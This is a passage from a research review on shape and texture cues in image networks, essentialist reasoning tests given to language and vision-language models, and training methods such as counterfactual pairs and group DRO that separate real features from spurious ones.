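Studies disagree about whether training with captions increases shape bias in convolutional networks. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation* reports a significant shape bias in convolutional CLIP models, while Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, describe the benefit as limited to transformers.

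Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which attach an image network to a language model so users can ask questions about a picture. When these models classified images into the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. The image network inside many of them scored about 60 per cent on its own. The language model seemed to determine which cue the final answer followed. In the models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, it assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. In one of these models, the other cue's category rarely ranked second.

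One model's shape bias also varied from 49 to 72 per cent depending on the wording of the prompt, with little effect on its accuracy. Instructions had a similarly limited effect on people, whose shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 per cent when they were told to go by texture. The commercial models in the study, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now several generations old, so these figures may not describe current products.

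Two 2026 papers point in the same direction for smaller models. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* found that adding guidance from language to ordinary labelled training shifted image networks from texture towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* reports that generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them, favour shape more than traditional convolutional networks do. Both used cue-conflict images, so any faults in that test affect both results.

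### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, turned the original title into its opposite. They raised three objections to how the 2018 experiment was done:

1. The "texture" included other cues. Style transfer also copied colour and pieces of local shape. A texture made from many chairs, for example, still contains recognisable parts of chairs.
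2. The texture covered the background as well as the object. A convolutional network gathers evidence from the whole image, so the texture's category had more area in its favour.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves simple silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

The first two objections apply to the networks' scores and the third to the human score, so together they suggest that the measured gap could be larger than the real one. The third probably can't explain most of the human result, because people kept a shape bias of about 70 per cent even when told to ignore shape.

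Burgert and colleagues used a test that weakens one cue and leaves the others in place, instead of putting cues in conflict. They chose 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but tries to preserve edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Each of the 20 human participants saw only one version of any picture and chose its category from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

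| Who classified the images | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

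The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Training the same network with a newer method, which included stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, removed much of this weakness. The ordinary vision transformer was little better than the retrained ResNet-50, which counts against the idea that transformers are naturally more sensitive to shape. CLIP came closest to people on every cue except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

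The drop to 28 per cent followed a much more severe change to the pictures than the drop to 80 per cent. The researchers measured both kinds of change on ImageNet pictures. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left all the texture but only about 18 per cent of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the test left about 52 per cent of the texture and 80 per cent of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have caused a larger drop. The test shows that ResNet-50 needs more than texture, but it does not reliably establish which of the two cues matters more.

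Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Some training methods blank out parts of pictures, which could get a network used to broken-up objects. Part of the improvement from 28 to 62 per cent may therefore come from practice with similar damage rather than better use of shape.

The small-patch networks from the 2018 experiment make the 28 per cent easier to interpret. A version limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 86 per cent of the time. The tiles in the 6-by-6 grid were slightly larger, at about 37 pixels across. The two tests are scored differently, but small regions evidently contain a lot of information about the label. The standard ResNet-50 seems to have failed because it had learned to use structure that extends beyond a single tile, which shuffling destroyed.

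### Preference, reliance and ability

The two experiments can both be right, because a network can favour texture over shape when the two conflict without relying on texture to recognise ordinary images. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, and outputs the highest-scoring category if it has at least 2 points. For the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network outputs "elephant". The same happens whenever texture and shape conflict, so its shape bias is zero. But if someone removes the fur texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and the network outputs "cat".

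Burgert and colleagues' results therefore undermine the inference that ResNet-50 recognises cats mainly by their fur, but they don't overturn the finding that classifications of the original conflict images usually follow texture rather than shape. Whether that would still be true with better-made conflict images is a separate question.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, respond to both sides. They agree that the original images are faulty. When people tried to name the texture's category, their agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Convolutional networks choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels named the shape correctly for 4 per cent of the images and the texture for 21 per cent. Limiting the choice to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20 and 30 per cent, so some of the apparent recognition came from removing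 labels the networks would otherwise have chosen.

Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias ratio. A network that gets the shape right 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent. A network that scores 80 and 20 per cent has the same shape bias, though it recognises both cues far better. A network's shape bias can also rise only because it has become worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues fault Burgert and colleagues for still relying on ratios and for not fully accounting for fine-grained texture.

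Burgert and colleagues' alternative test uses 6,000 images, each showing only a shape or only a texture. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's position in the network's ranking of all labels, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. This supports their conclusion that the network does not depend heavily on texture. But the new images never set one cue against the other, and the researchers picked categories that are easy to recognise from one cue. The 0.49 therefore compares how well ResNet-50 can recognise each cue alone. It does not measure which cue the network prefers in a conflict, or how much it relies on texture in ordinary photographs.

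The new test also gave different results for some training methods. Adversarial training, which had strongly raised shape bias in 2021, produced no significant shift towards shape. Two families of large models favoured shape throughout: OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The results for OpenCLIP on the original images had been unclear.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) directly measured models' ability to use global shape in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so they have the same texture and differ only in arrangement. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly.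 With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs.

Among 86 models, a transformer trained on labels got 23.6 per cent of the pairs right, while one of the same size trained with captions got 77.8 per cent, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The best models approached human performance. Training on restyled images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but improved this score little or not at all. Much of the rise in shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent may therefore reflect weaker use of texture, or better use of local shape, rather than a new ability to detect how an object's parts fit together.

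Doshi and colleagues then tested how a DINOv2 transformer solved the task by restricting which image patches could exchange information in a middle layer. When each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the model's score fell sharply. Blocking those neighbours and allowing only more distant connections made little difference. The model's answers on these images therefore depended on relations across the whole picture.

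Two other papers from 2026 also distinguish a model's preference for shape from its ability to use it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested models on images whose texture had been destroyed while some of the edges remained. On images derived from one convolutional network, a vision transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than a different convolutional network did. The transformer should have done better if shape bias meant skill at reading outlines. But *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that probes could use shape to separate an object from its background in most of the recent transformers tested. In several of them, randomising the textures made no difference. These models represent the object's shape, though the probes do not show how much the models' labels depend on it.

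### Visible cues and hidden properties

These experiments all vary features that a camera can record, so none directly tests whether a network tracks a hidden property. The cat with elephant skin has no true category, since the image could show a cat in a costume, an elephant-hide sculpture or no real object at all. In the raccoon story, by contrast, children know that the animal began life as a raccoon, so their answer can be right or wrong. People label the conflict images mostly by shape, but this doesn't show that they were thinking about what was inside the objects.

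Removing one cue at a time comes closer to the first test of tracking, because a photographed cat is still a cat after someone shuffles the image's tiles or removes its colour. A network that keeps its answer depends less on the removed cue. But none of the experiments applies the second test, which would replace the cat with a lookalike of another kind. The anagrams change the object while keeping the tiles, but the new arrangement is as visible as the old one.

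Increasing a network's shape bias can also make it less accurate. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one modified to favour shape, retraining only the last layer of each for the new categories. The modified network was more accurate on sketches (57.6 per cent against 54.5) but much less accurate on dog breeds (45.0 per cent against 71.5). Many breeds have similar outlines, so a network that makes less use of the coat loses some of the best evidence of ancestry.

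The most useful visible cue also differs between types of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the colour datasets, which included photographs of skin and microscope images of blood cells. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, which helps to distinguish a field from a residential area. Training a skin-lesion network to rely on outlines, as people do when they recognise objects, could make it worse at detecting cancer.

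## How language and vision-language models answer the essentialism tasks

A language model, which learns from a very large collection of text, can do Keil's surgery task in much the same form as a child. It receives the story and answers whether the animal is now a raccoon or a skunk. The story can include the fact that the animal was born a raccoon, which a photograph of the dyed animal doesn't show. Vision-language models can also do tasks that include pictures.

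### GPT-3 and the surgery stories

Zhang, She and colleagues (2023), in *You are what you're for*, gave stories from earlier psychology experiments to OpenAI's GPT-3 and BigScience's BLOOM, both now several generations old. Besides the work of Keil, Gelman and Wellman, and Rose and Nichols, they used studies by Waxman and colleagues, Hampton and colleagues, and Barton and Komatsu. Some stories describe a transformation, and others describe an animal raised by another species, like Edith the cow. They asked each question 50 times, and the table gives the percentage of answers that matched those of most people in the original study.

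| Stories from | Task | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues | Transformation | 91 | 68 |
| Rose and Nichols, 2019 | Transformation | 75 | 48 |
| Rose and Nichols, 2019 | Upbringing | 69 | 48 |
| Barton and Komatsu | Transformation | 72 | 2 |
| Rose and Nichols, 2020 | Transformation | 63 | 59 |
| Rose and Nichols, 2020 | Upbringing | 70 | 65 |
| Keil | Transformation | 49 | 42 |
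| Gelman and Wellman | Transformation | 37 | 75 |
| Gelman and Wellman | Upbringing | 19 | 40 |
| Waxman and colleagues | Upbringing | 7 | 27 |

The 91 per cent is best read as a control, because in those stories the animal came to look and act like another species and people also said it had changed. In the other stories, GPT-3's answers came closest to people's when the story mentioned what a thing is for or what it is made of. Without that information, it rarely agreed with people about an adopted animal. Some mismatches may be answers that named neither option, which the researchers recorded as "unsure".

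Zhang and colleagues then wrote new stories about twelve things: four animals, four artifacts such as a bed and a keychain, and four non-living natural things such as lightning and soil. They asked GPT-3 what each was for and used its most frequent answer as the thing's purpose, such as producing eggs for a chicken. In one story, scientists carry out a procedure to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, but tests show that it doesn't produce eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. GPT-3 had to answer "chicken" or "worm". Other versions changed the looks, both the looks and the purpose, or neither.

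A change of purpose raised the probability that GPT-3 would name the new thing by 0.80, and a change of appearance raised it by 0.11. When the stories described composition instead of purpose, the effects were 0.46 for composition and 0.26 for appearance. In the last experiment, which included all three, the effect of purpose exceeded that of composition by 0.74 for artifacts and 0.59 for animals, but by only 0.07 for things like lightning, which have no obvious purpose. BLOOM showed the same tendency far more weakly, with an effect of 0.15 for purpose, and many of its answers were unclear.

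Zhang and colleagues conclude that language alone may be enough to transmit essentialist beliefs. GPT-3 had learned only from text, so the results show that text contains enough information to produce these answers. It is less clear that the answers reflect a belief about essences. The purpose in each story was the one GPT-3 had most often given for that animal or object, so the model might simply have named the option that best fit the activity described. Zhang and colleagues consider this explanation and reply that the transformation task is the classic test of essentialism, but this assumes that the task measures the same thing in a language model as in a person.

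Their better argument comes from the wording of the stories. The sentence about appearance contained the category's own name ("looked like a chicken"), which should have been a strong cue if GPT-3 were only matching associated words. But people often write "looked like a chicken" about something that isn't one, and GPT-3 could have learned from such sentences to discount the phrase.

The researchers used a smaller version of GPT-3 for the published stories than for the new ones, so the stronger results on the new stories may be partly due to the larger model. They also didn't give the new stories to people, so those results can't be compared with human answers to the same stories. In Rose and colleagues' museum study, looks affected children's answers at least as much as purpose did. GPT-3's answers hardly depended on looks, so they didn't closely match children's.

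### GPT-4 on mops, raccoons and property P

The next generation of models matched people more closely. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) used stories that psychologists had written to study how people think about artifacts. In one, Jane wants to wipe up a spill, so she ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later, John presses the cloth against another spill. The question was how appropriate it would be to call the object a mop. Altered versions each changed one thing: why Jane made the object, what John wanted, what he did with it, or its physical structure (plastic bags instead of cloth).

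A change in the object's physical structure lowered the rating most for people and GPT-4, while a change in what John did mattered more for GPT-3. Across all the questions, including whether the spill would get wiped up, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.67 for GPT-3. The reason Jane made the object had little effect once the story described its structure, so purpose doesn't always matter most. Musker and Pavlick tested only three kinds of object, and they hesitate to treat GPT-4's success as evidence that it processes words as people do.

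In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on property induction. They wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. They called the property "property P", so nobody could know the answer in advance. People think, for example, that robins having property P is better evidence about sparrows than about geese. GPT-4 reproduced this similarity effect and several others. GPT-3.5 mostly failed, often because its choice depended on the order of the two arguments.

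People are less confident that bees have a property when they hear that flies and orangutans have it than when they hear only about flies, probably because the orangutans suggest that the property has nothing to do with being an insect. GPT-4's clearest failure was to treat the orangutans as additional evidence that bees have the property.

In a second experiment, people and models rated 1,168 single arguments. For conclusions about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted people's ratings nearly as well as a formula that psychologists had designed for the purpose, the similarity-coverage model:

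strength = α × (similarity of the conclusion to the nearest premise) + (1 − α) × (average similarity of the category's members to the nearest premise)

Han and colleagues set α to 0.5. Suppose that robins have property P, that a robin's similarity is 0.9 to a sparrow and 0.3 to a goose, and that birds' average similarity to a robin is 0.5. The argument that sparrows also have P then has a strength of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, and the argument that geese do has a strength of 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. The formula uses only similarity ratings, so answers like these can arise without any idea of a hidden nature.

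This formula, like the one Sloutsky and Fisher proposed for children, has no term for the property in question, so real properties are a harder test. Han and colleagues tried a few. People think that if vampire bats travel at a certain speed after eating, mosquitoes are likely to do the same, because both feed on blood. GPT-4 answered that ladybirds were better evidence about mosquitoes, since both are insects. Its answers followed overall similarity in all four examples where people's do not. It did use cause and effect elsewhere, answering that rabbits are more likely to get a property from carrots than carrots from rabbits. These are single answers, so they suggest where GPT-4 was weak but don't measure how often it failed.

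Han and colleagues also gave both models Keil's stories. GPT-4 answered that the altered raccoon was still a raccoon because its genetic make-up had not changed, and that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. Keil's nine-year-olds answered the same way. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer about the coffeepot but called the animal both a skunk and a raccoon. Han and colleagues warn that GPT-4's training text had probably included these questions in some form.

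### Bears, all bears and some bears

More recent studies reduce this problem by using invented words and properties. But their tasks differ from Keil's and they mostly test small models, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond to his stories.

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated an experiment in which Gelman and colleagues told people about an unfamiliar property of bears. Children aged four and older were most willing to extend the property to a new bear after hearing about "all bears", less willing after the generic "bears", and least willing after "some bears".

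The children in that experiment had first shown that they understood the words, so Padmanabhan and colleagues gave ten vision-language models similar pretests. One asked whether a picture showed an aardvark, for example, and whether it showed other things. Another asked about "all" and "some". Asked whether all the blocks on a table were red, many models wrongly answered "no" when all 20 were. Only two models, both versions of Qwen3-VL, passed reliably.

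These two models then answered questions about 50 animate and 50 inanimate categories that both could identify without error. The properties were new, such as being "daxable" or having "the T9 hormone". With or without a picture, both models gave "yes" the highest probability after a sentence about "all bears", a lower one after "bears" and the lowest after "some bears". Generic sentences, such as those about "bears", also had less effect for inanimate categories than for animate ones.

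Anyone who takes "bears" to mean "most bears" would put the three sentences in the same order, whether or not they think bears share a nature. The difference between animate and inanimate categories is more suggestive, because the sentences had the same form for both. It fits Gelman's view that people essentialize animals more readily than chairs. But people also use generics mainly about animals, and the models could have learned this pattern from text.

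Padmanabhan and colleagues also examined the larger model's activations to see whether it merely distinguished the words "all" and "some". They added paraphrases, such as "every bear" for "all bears" and "a bear is daxable" for the generic. In the middle layers, sentences with similar meanings had similar activations despite the different wording. They did not intervene on these activations, so it is unknown whether the models' answers depended on them.

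### From "parrot" to "bird"

A model might learn from text that parrots are birds and then use this fact to recognise a bird in a picture. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) tested this by joining a small language model to a network that had learned from images without any text. The researchers left both unchanged and trained only a network connecting them, using questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?"

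In the strictest version, training included 1,216 specific categories but no picture labelled with any of the 53 broader ones, such as "bird" or "vehicle". The combined model still recognised the broader categories in new pictures better than chance. When the researchers replaced the language model's learned weights with random ones, performance fell close to chance, so the knowledge that parrots are birds must have come from text.

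The link between "crow" and "bird" came from text, but the model could use it only if the things with bird names looked alike. When Xu and colleagues trained it to call kayaks "crows" and hummus "cardinals", it did not go on to find birds in those pictures, as it would have if it were just applying a rule that anything called a crow is a bird. It did nearly as well as with the correct names when they swapped names only within a category, so that penguins became "crows" and eagles became "cardinals".

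A smaller experiment suggests that the model can extend the word "bird" to a group of pictures that look like each other but have nothing to do with birds. Xu and colleagues swapped all the names between pairs of categories that were about equally uniform in appearance, so that pictures of school supplies, for instance, got the names of birds. On the broader categories, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 51.5 with the swapped names, 57.5 with the correct names and 34.7 for chance. The difference between swapped and correct names was not statistically significant. Relying on shared appearance is useful for recognising ordinary birds, but it would presumably fail on lookalikes such as Kripke's tiger-like reptiles.

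### New names for altered objects

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested how far models extend a name as an object changes. They generated pictures of 90 things, of which 30 were familiar (such as a chair), 30 were combinations (such as a boar crossed with a toaster) and 30 were new. They gave each one an invented name, such as "blomwich" for a chair. They then used an image program to alter each picture in up to 20 steps, for example by removing one part after another, deforming the shape or changing the texture. Five vision-language models and 30 people were shown the original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the name.

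People and models largely agreed about which changes mattered. Changes to an object's parts or shape lowered ratings most, while changes to colour or background had little effect. Rank correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the type of change. However, the models' ratings for the name fell more slowly. Ten steps into removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

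Part of this difference comes from a tendency to agree. The researchers showed one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of unrelated objects and asked the same question. It most often gave a rating of 3, but it rated 30 per cent of the pairs 6. A high rating from this model is therefore weak evidence that it classifies two pictured objects as the same kind of thing.

People were also about two points more willing to keep the name for a heavily altered familiar object than for a heavily altered new one, whereas the models' answers differed little between the two. Tür and colleagues think this fits essentialism, since people may believe that a familiar category rests on properties that a change of appearance can't remove. A simpler explanation is that people have seen many different chairs but only one picture of the new object, so they have more reason to think an odd-looking chair is still a chair.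 The familiar things also included both animals and artifacts, and essentialism predicts more resistance to change for an axolotl than for a wallet.

### How the wording of training text matters

If models learn about categories from text, then the way people write about categories should affect what they learn. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied this in *LECAT*. They measured how strongly a model connects a category with a feature, such as airplanes with "fast", by comparing the probability of that word with the probability of the model's favourite next word:

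G = log p(feature) − log p(most likely word)

G is 0 when the feature is the model's most probable word. If "fast" has a probability of 0.2 and the most probable word has 0.4, G is log 0.5, or about −0.69. A model that uses its knowledge flexibly should produce the highest G for airplanes with strong engines, and a lower G for plain "airplanes" that is about the same for red airplanes. G should be lower still for airplanes with broken engines and lowest for slow airplanes.

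Mun and colleagues tested 199 pairs of categories and features on twelve models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 3, whose training text is public. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details. The plain category scored about as high as the version with an irrelevant detail, or higher, in 71.4 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 95.5 per cent for two of the larger ones. But larger models were worse at using helpful details. A strengthening context raised G in 81.9 per cent of cases for the smallest model and in about half for the largest. No model reliably distinguished a broken airplane from a slow one.

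Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the plain sentence. The training text gives this some support. In both families, models tended to have less flexible knowledge of features that people stated in plain, repeated sentences, though the correlations were weak and not statistically significant. For example, 67 per cent of the passages linking blueberries with antioxidants just repeated the claim, and the models did especially badly on this pair.

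To test cause and effect, the researchers trained a small language model from scratch on children's stories with added sentences about two invented groups, poor "valins" and fast "pezzdens". One version of the training text repeated plain statements. Others gave individual examples, exceptions, or contexts that made the feature more or less likely, and one mixed all of these. The mixture produced the expected order in 51 per cent of comparisons, plain repetition in 47 per cent and exceptions alone in about 41 per cent.

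In the separate comparisons, a strengthening context raised the feature's score only 3 per cent of the time after plain repetition, compared with 62 per cent after training on contexts. But repetition gave the best result for ignoring irrelevant details, at 90 per cent. Memorising the exact sentence would explain both of repetition's results, because any added words, helpful or irrelevant, would then make the feature less likely. The model trained on contexts had the advantage of practising on sentences like those in the test, and results from two invented groups in a small model are limited evidence about large ones.

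This result differs from the effect of generic sentences on children. Hearing many generics about Zarpies led children to think of them as a real kind with inborn traits, and they could apply that belief to new questions, whereas the small model mainly learned the sentence itself. The pairs in *LECAT* include ordinary facts, such as lemons being yellow, and stereotypes about nationality and gender, such as men being childish. The study measures how strongly a model links a category with a feature and doesn't test whether the model believes the category has a hidden nature.

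### Stating a hidden fact and detecting it

Psychologists infer a child's belief in an essence from the child's answers, so it would be unfair to dismiss a model's answers just because we can't observe the concept behind them. But a model may have been trained on the research about essentialism, whereas the four-year-olds who predicted Edith's tail didn't know about it, and control groups ruled out several simpler explanations of the children's answers.

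GPT-4's answer about the raccoon has no such controls. People have retold Keil's story for decades, usually concluding that the animal is still a raccoon, and a model that had learned these retellings could repeat both the answer and the reason. Its answer might then stay the same even if the story were changed so that the doctors start with a skunk, or so that the animal turns out to have had skunk parents and skunk young. Asplin's use of the hoatzin suggests another check, since few texts describe doctors making a hoatzin look like a goose.

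Tests need varied stories, even when the stories are new. GPT-3 was sensitive to purpose in Zhang and colleagues' stories but gave the answer people give in only 19 per cent of cases on Gelman and Wellman's adoption stories, so a single belief about animals' natures doesn't explain its answers well. Newer models may be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to early language models was not always useful, but that highly capable models behave coherently enough for attributed beliefs to predict their behaviour. A sceptic can accept this claim about prediction while denying that the models believe anything. The claim also concerns beliefs in general, so whether a belief in essences would predict a current model's answers across surgery, adoption and induction still has to be tested.

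A model that passed all these checks would give the right weight to a hidden fact stated in words, which is more than Keil's youngest children managed. Its answer would stay the same when the described looks changed and would change when the described nature did, as the two tests of tracking require. But the model, like the children, would be told the hidden fact. A model that reads "the lump looks like gold, but a chemist found that it is pyrite" can answer "pyrite" without being able to tell gold from pyrite using a photograph or a density reading.

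A task with pictures doesn't necessarily test detection. In the bear experiment, the question with the picture was whether "this bear" had the hormone, so the text already named the category. The pretest required the models to identify the animal, and it was much harder. The best of the ten models answered all 20 questions correctly for 66.2 per cent of categories, and the hardest questions were about something that looked similar to what was pictured.

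Other work finds a gap between what models can do with words and with images. *Perceptual Taxonomy* (2025) tested vision-language models on 28,033 multiple-choice questions about real and simulated scenes. Many of the questions required inferring an object's properties, which leading models at the time often struggled to do. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) found that models generalised differently from pictures than from descriptions. Success on a written story therefore doesn't show that a model would succeed on a test with images.

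A direct comparison would present the same hidden fact in two ways. In one version, the model would read that the skunk-like animal began life as a raccoon. In the other, it would have to infer this from evidence, such as close-up photographs of the animal's paws and teeth. Keil's story can't serve as the second version because its opening sentence identifies the animal as a raccoon.

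## Training data and objectives that separate a hidden property from its usual appearance

If every cow in a photo classifier's training pictures stands on grass, more pictures of the same sort won't teach it to go by the animal. The background loses its value as a cue only when the training signal includes cases where the background and the animal part, such as a cow on sand. Developers can collect such cases, make them by editing, or give more weight to the few they already have.

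### A second source of photographs

In the earlier example with cows and camels, the background matched the animal in 95 per cent of photographs and the network read the animal correctly in 90 per cent, so the most accurate rule followed the background. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of photographs from a second region, where the background matches in only 70 per cent and the network still reads the animal correctly in 90 per cent. The background then matches in (95 + 70)/2 = 82.5 per cent of the combined set, which is below the 90 per cent for reading the animal.

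| Background | Animal reading | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.825 × 0.90 = 0.7425 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.825 × 0.10 = 0.0825 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.175 × 0.90 = 0.1575 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.175 × 0.10 = 0.0175 |

The cues now disagree in 24 per cent of the photographs, and the animal reading is right in 0.1575/0.24 = 66 per cent of those. The best classifier for the combined set therefore follows the animal in every conflict. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the examples (empirical risk minimisation), is enough to produce it. In a third region where the background matches only 5 per cent of the time, this classifier would still be right 90 per cent of the time.

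The result depends on the share of photographs from each region. If more than 80 per cent come from the first region, the background matches in more than 90 per cent of the combined set, and the best classifier again uses the background. A trained network may also rely on the background more than the best classifier would, because backgrounds fill so much of a picture.

Even with an equal mix, the background affects the classifier's confidence, which is 98 per cent when the two cues agree. But in the third region, the classifier would be right only 32 per cent of the time when they agree. A developer who had a person check only the low-confidence pictures would miss most of the errors.

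### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two examples that differ in one factor. A developer can move a cow from grass to sand and keep the label "cow", or replace the cow with a camel on the same grass and change the label. Training on these pairs uses the two tests of tracking as training data. In the first region, the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of photographs. If every photograph gets a copy with the other background, 5 per cent of the copies match, so the background matches the animal in (95 + 5)/2 = 50 per cent of the enlarged set. The background is then no help in predicting the animal, and the best classifier ignores it even when setting its confidence.

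Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, produce such pictures in three steps:

1. A person marks which patches show the object in a few hundred pictures, and a small network learns from these to find the object in all the others.
2. A program cuts out each object and fills the hole it leaves in the background.
3. During training, each object appears on backgrounds drawn at random, sometimes resized or rotated.

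The filling doesn't have to be realistic. Scrambled pixels often worked nearly as well as a network built to complete pictures.

Separating a property from its usual appearance is harder in text. In a common language task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first. The people who wrote the examples often used words such as "never" or "nobody" to create a contradiction, so these words predict the label. In an example about Nepal from *UNMASK* (2026), the first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples can take the pagoda form, and the second says that neither can. The odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high when two sentences contrast absolute words in this way. The paper's program rewrote the pair to remove four such patterns while keeping the contradiction.

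Another approach edits examples so that the label changes but the phrase that predicted it stays. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases that best predict the label. A language model then makes small changes to examples containing them, so that each phrase occurs with conflicting labels and no longer favours one.

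Both approaches depend on knowing what an edit changed. *UNMASK*'s rewritten pair would teach the wrong lesson if the rewrite had also removed the contradiction along with the absolute words. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that checks each edit. A program edits a picture until it should belong to another class. A teacher, which must be able to recognise the real feature, then judges whether that feature changed. If only the surface changed, the procedure adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. Otherwise it discards the picture.

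Developers can also use pairs to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings of answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that ought to matter, and labels the better one. Editing an answer to change that quality can accidentally change surface features too, for example by adding bullet points. The method therefore also puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them ties, which a reward model gets wrong if it gives extra credit for bullet points alone.

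### Minimising the loss of the worst group

A developer who cannot edit the examples can change how much each one counts. Waterbirds, the dataset of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, has 4,795 training pictures, but only 56 show water birds on land and 184 show land birds on water. An average over all the pictures barely registers errors on the 56. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average with the loss of the worst group, where each combination of label and background is a group. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for

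min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

Here θ is the network's weights and g is a group. In the cow example with only the first region, the background rule misclassifies 5 per cent of all photographs but every cow on sand, so its worst-group error is 100 per cent. The animal rule misclassifies 10 per cent of every group. On the same photographs, the background rule therefore has the lower average error, but the animal rule has the lower worst-group error.

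To find this minimum, the training procedure gives each group a weight. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network by an amount proportional to that group's weight. With η set to 0.01, 100 examples from a group multiply its weight by 7.4 before rescaling if its loss stays at 2, and by 1.1 if its loss stays at 0.1.

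Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, fails if the network memorises its training pictures, because every group's loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent at telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or used a much stronger penalty on large weights, to keep the network from fitting every picture. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the stronger penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 84.6 per cent. Ordinary training with the same penalty had only 21.3 per cent, because the network achieved the lowest average loss by getting the rare pictures wrong.

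Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 water birds on land as for the 3,498 land birds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4 per cent with group DRO and 63.7 per cent with ordinary training. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 93.5 per cent compared with 97.0, because the background helps classify pictures like those in the training set.

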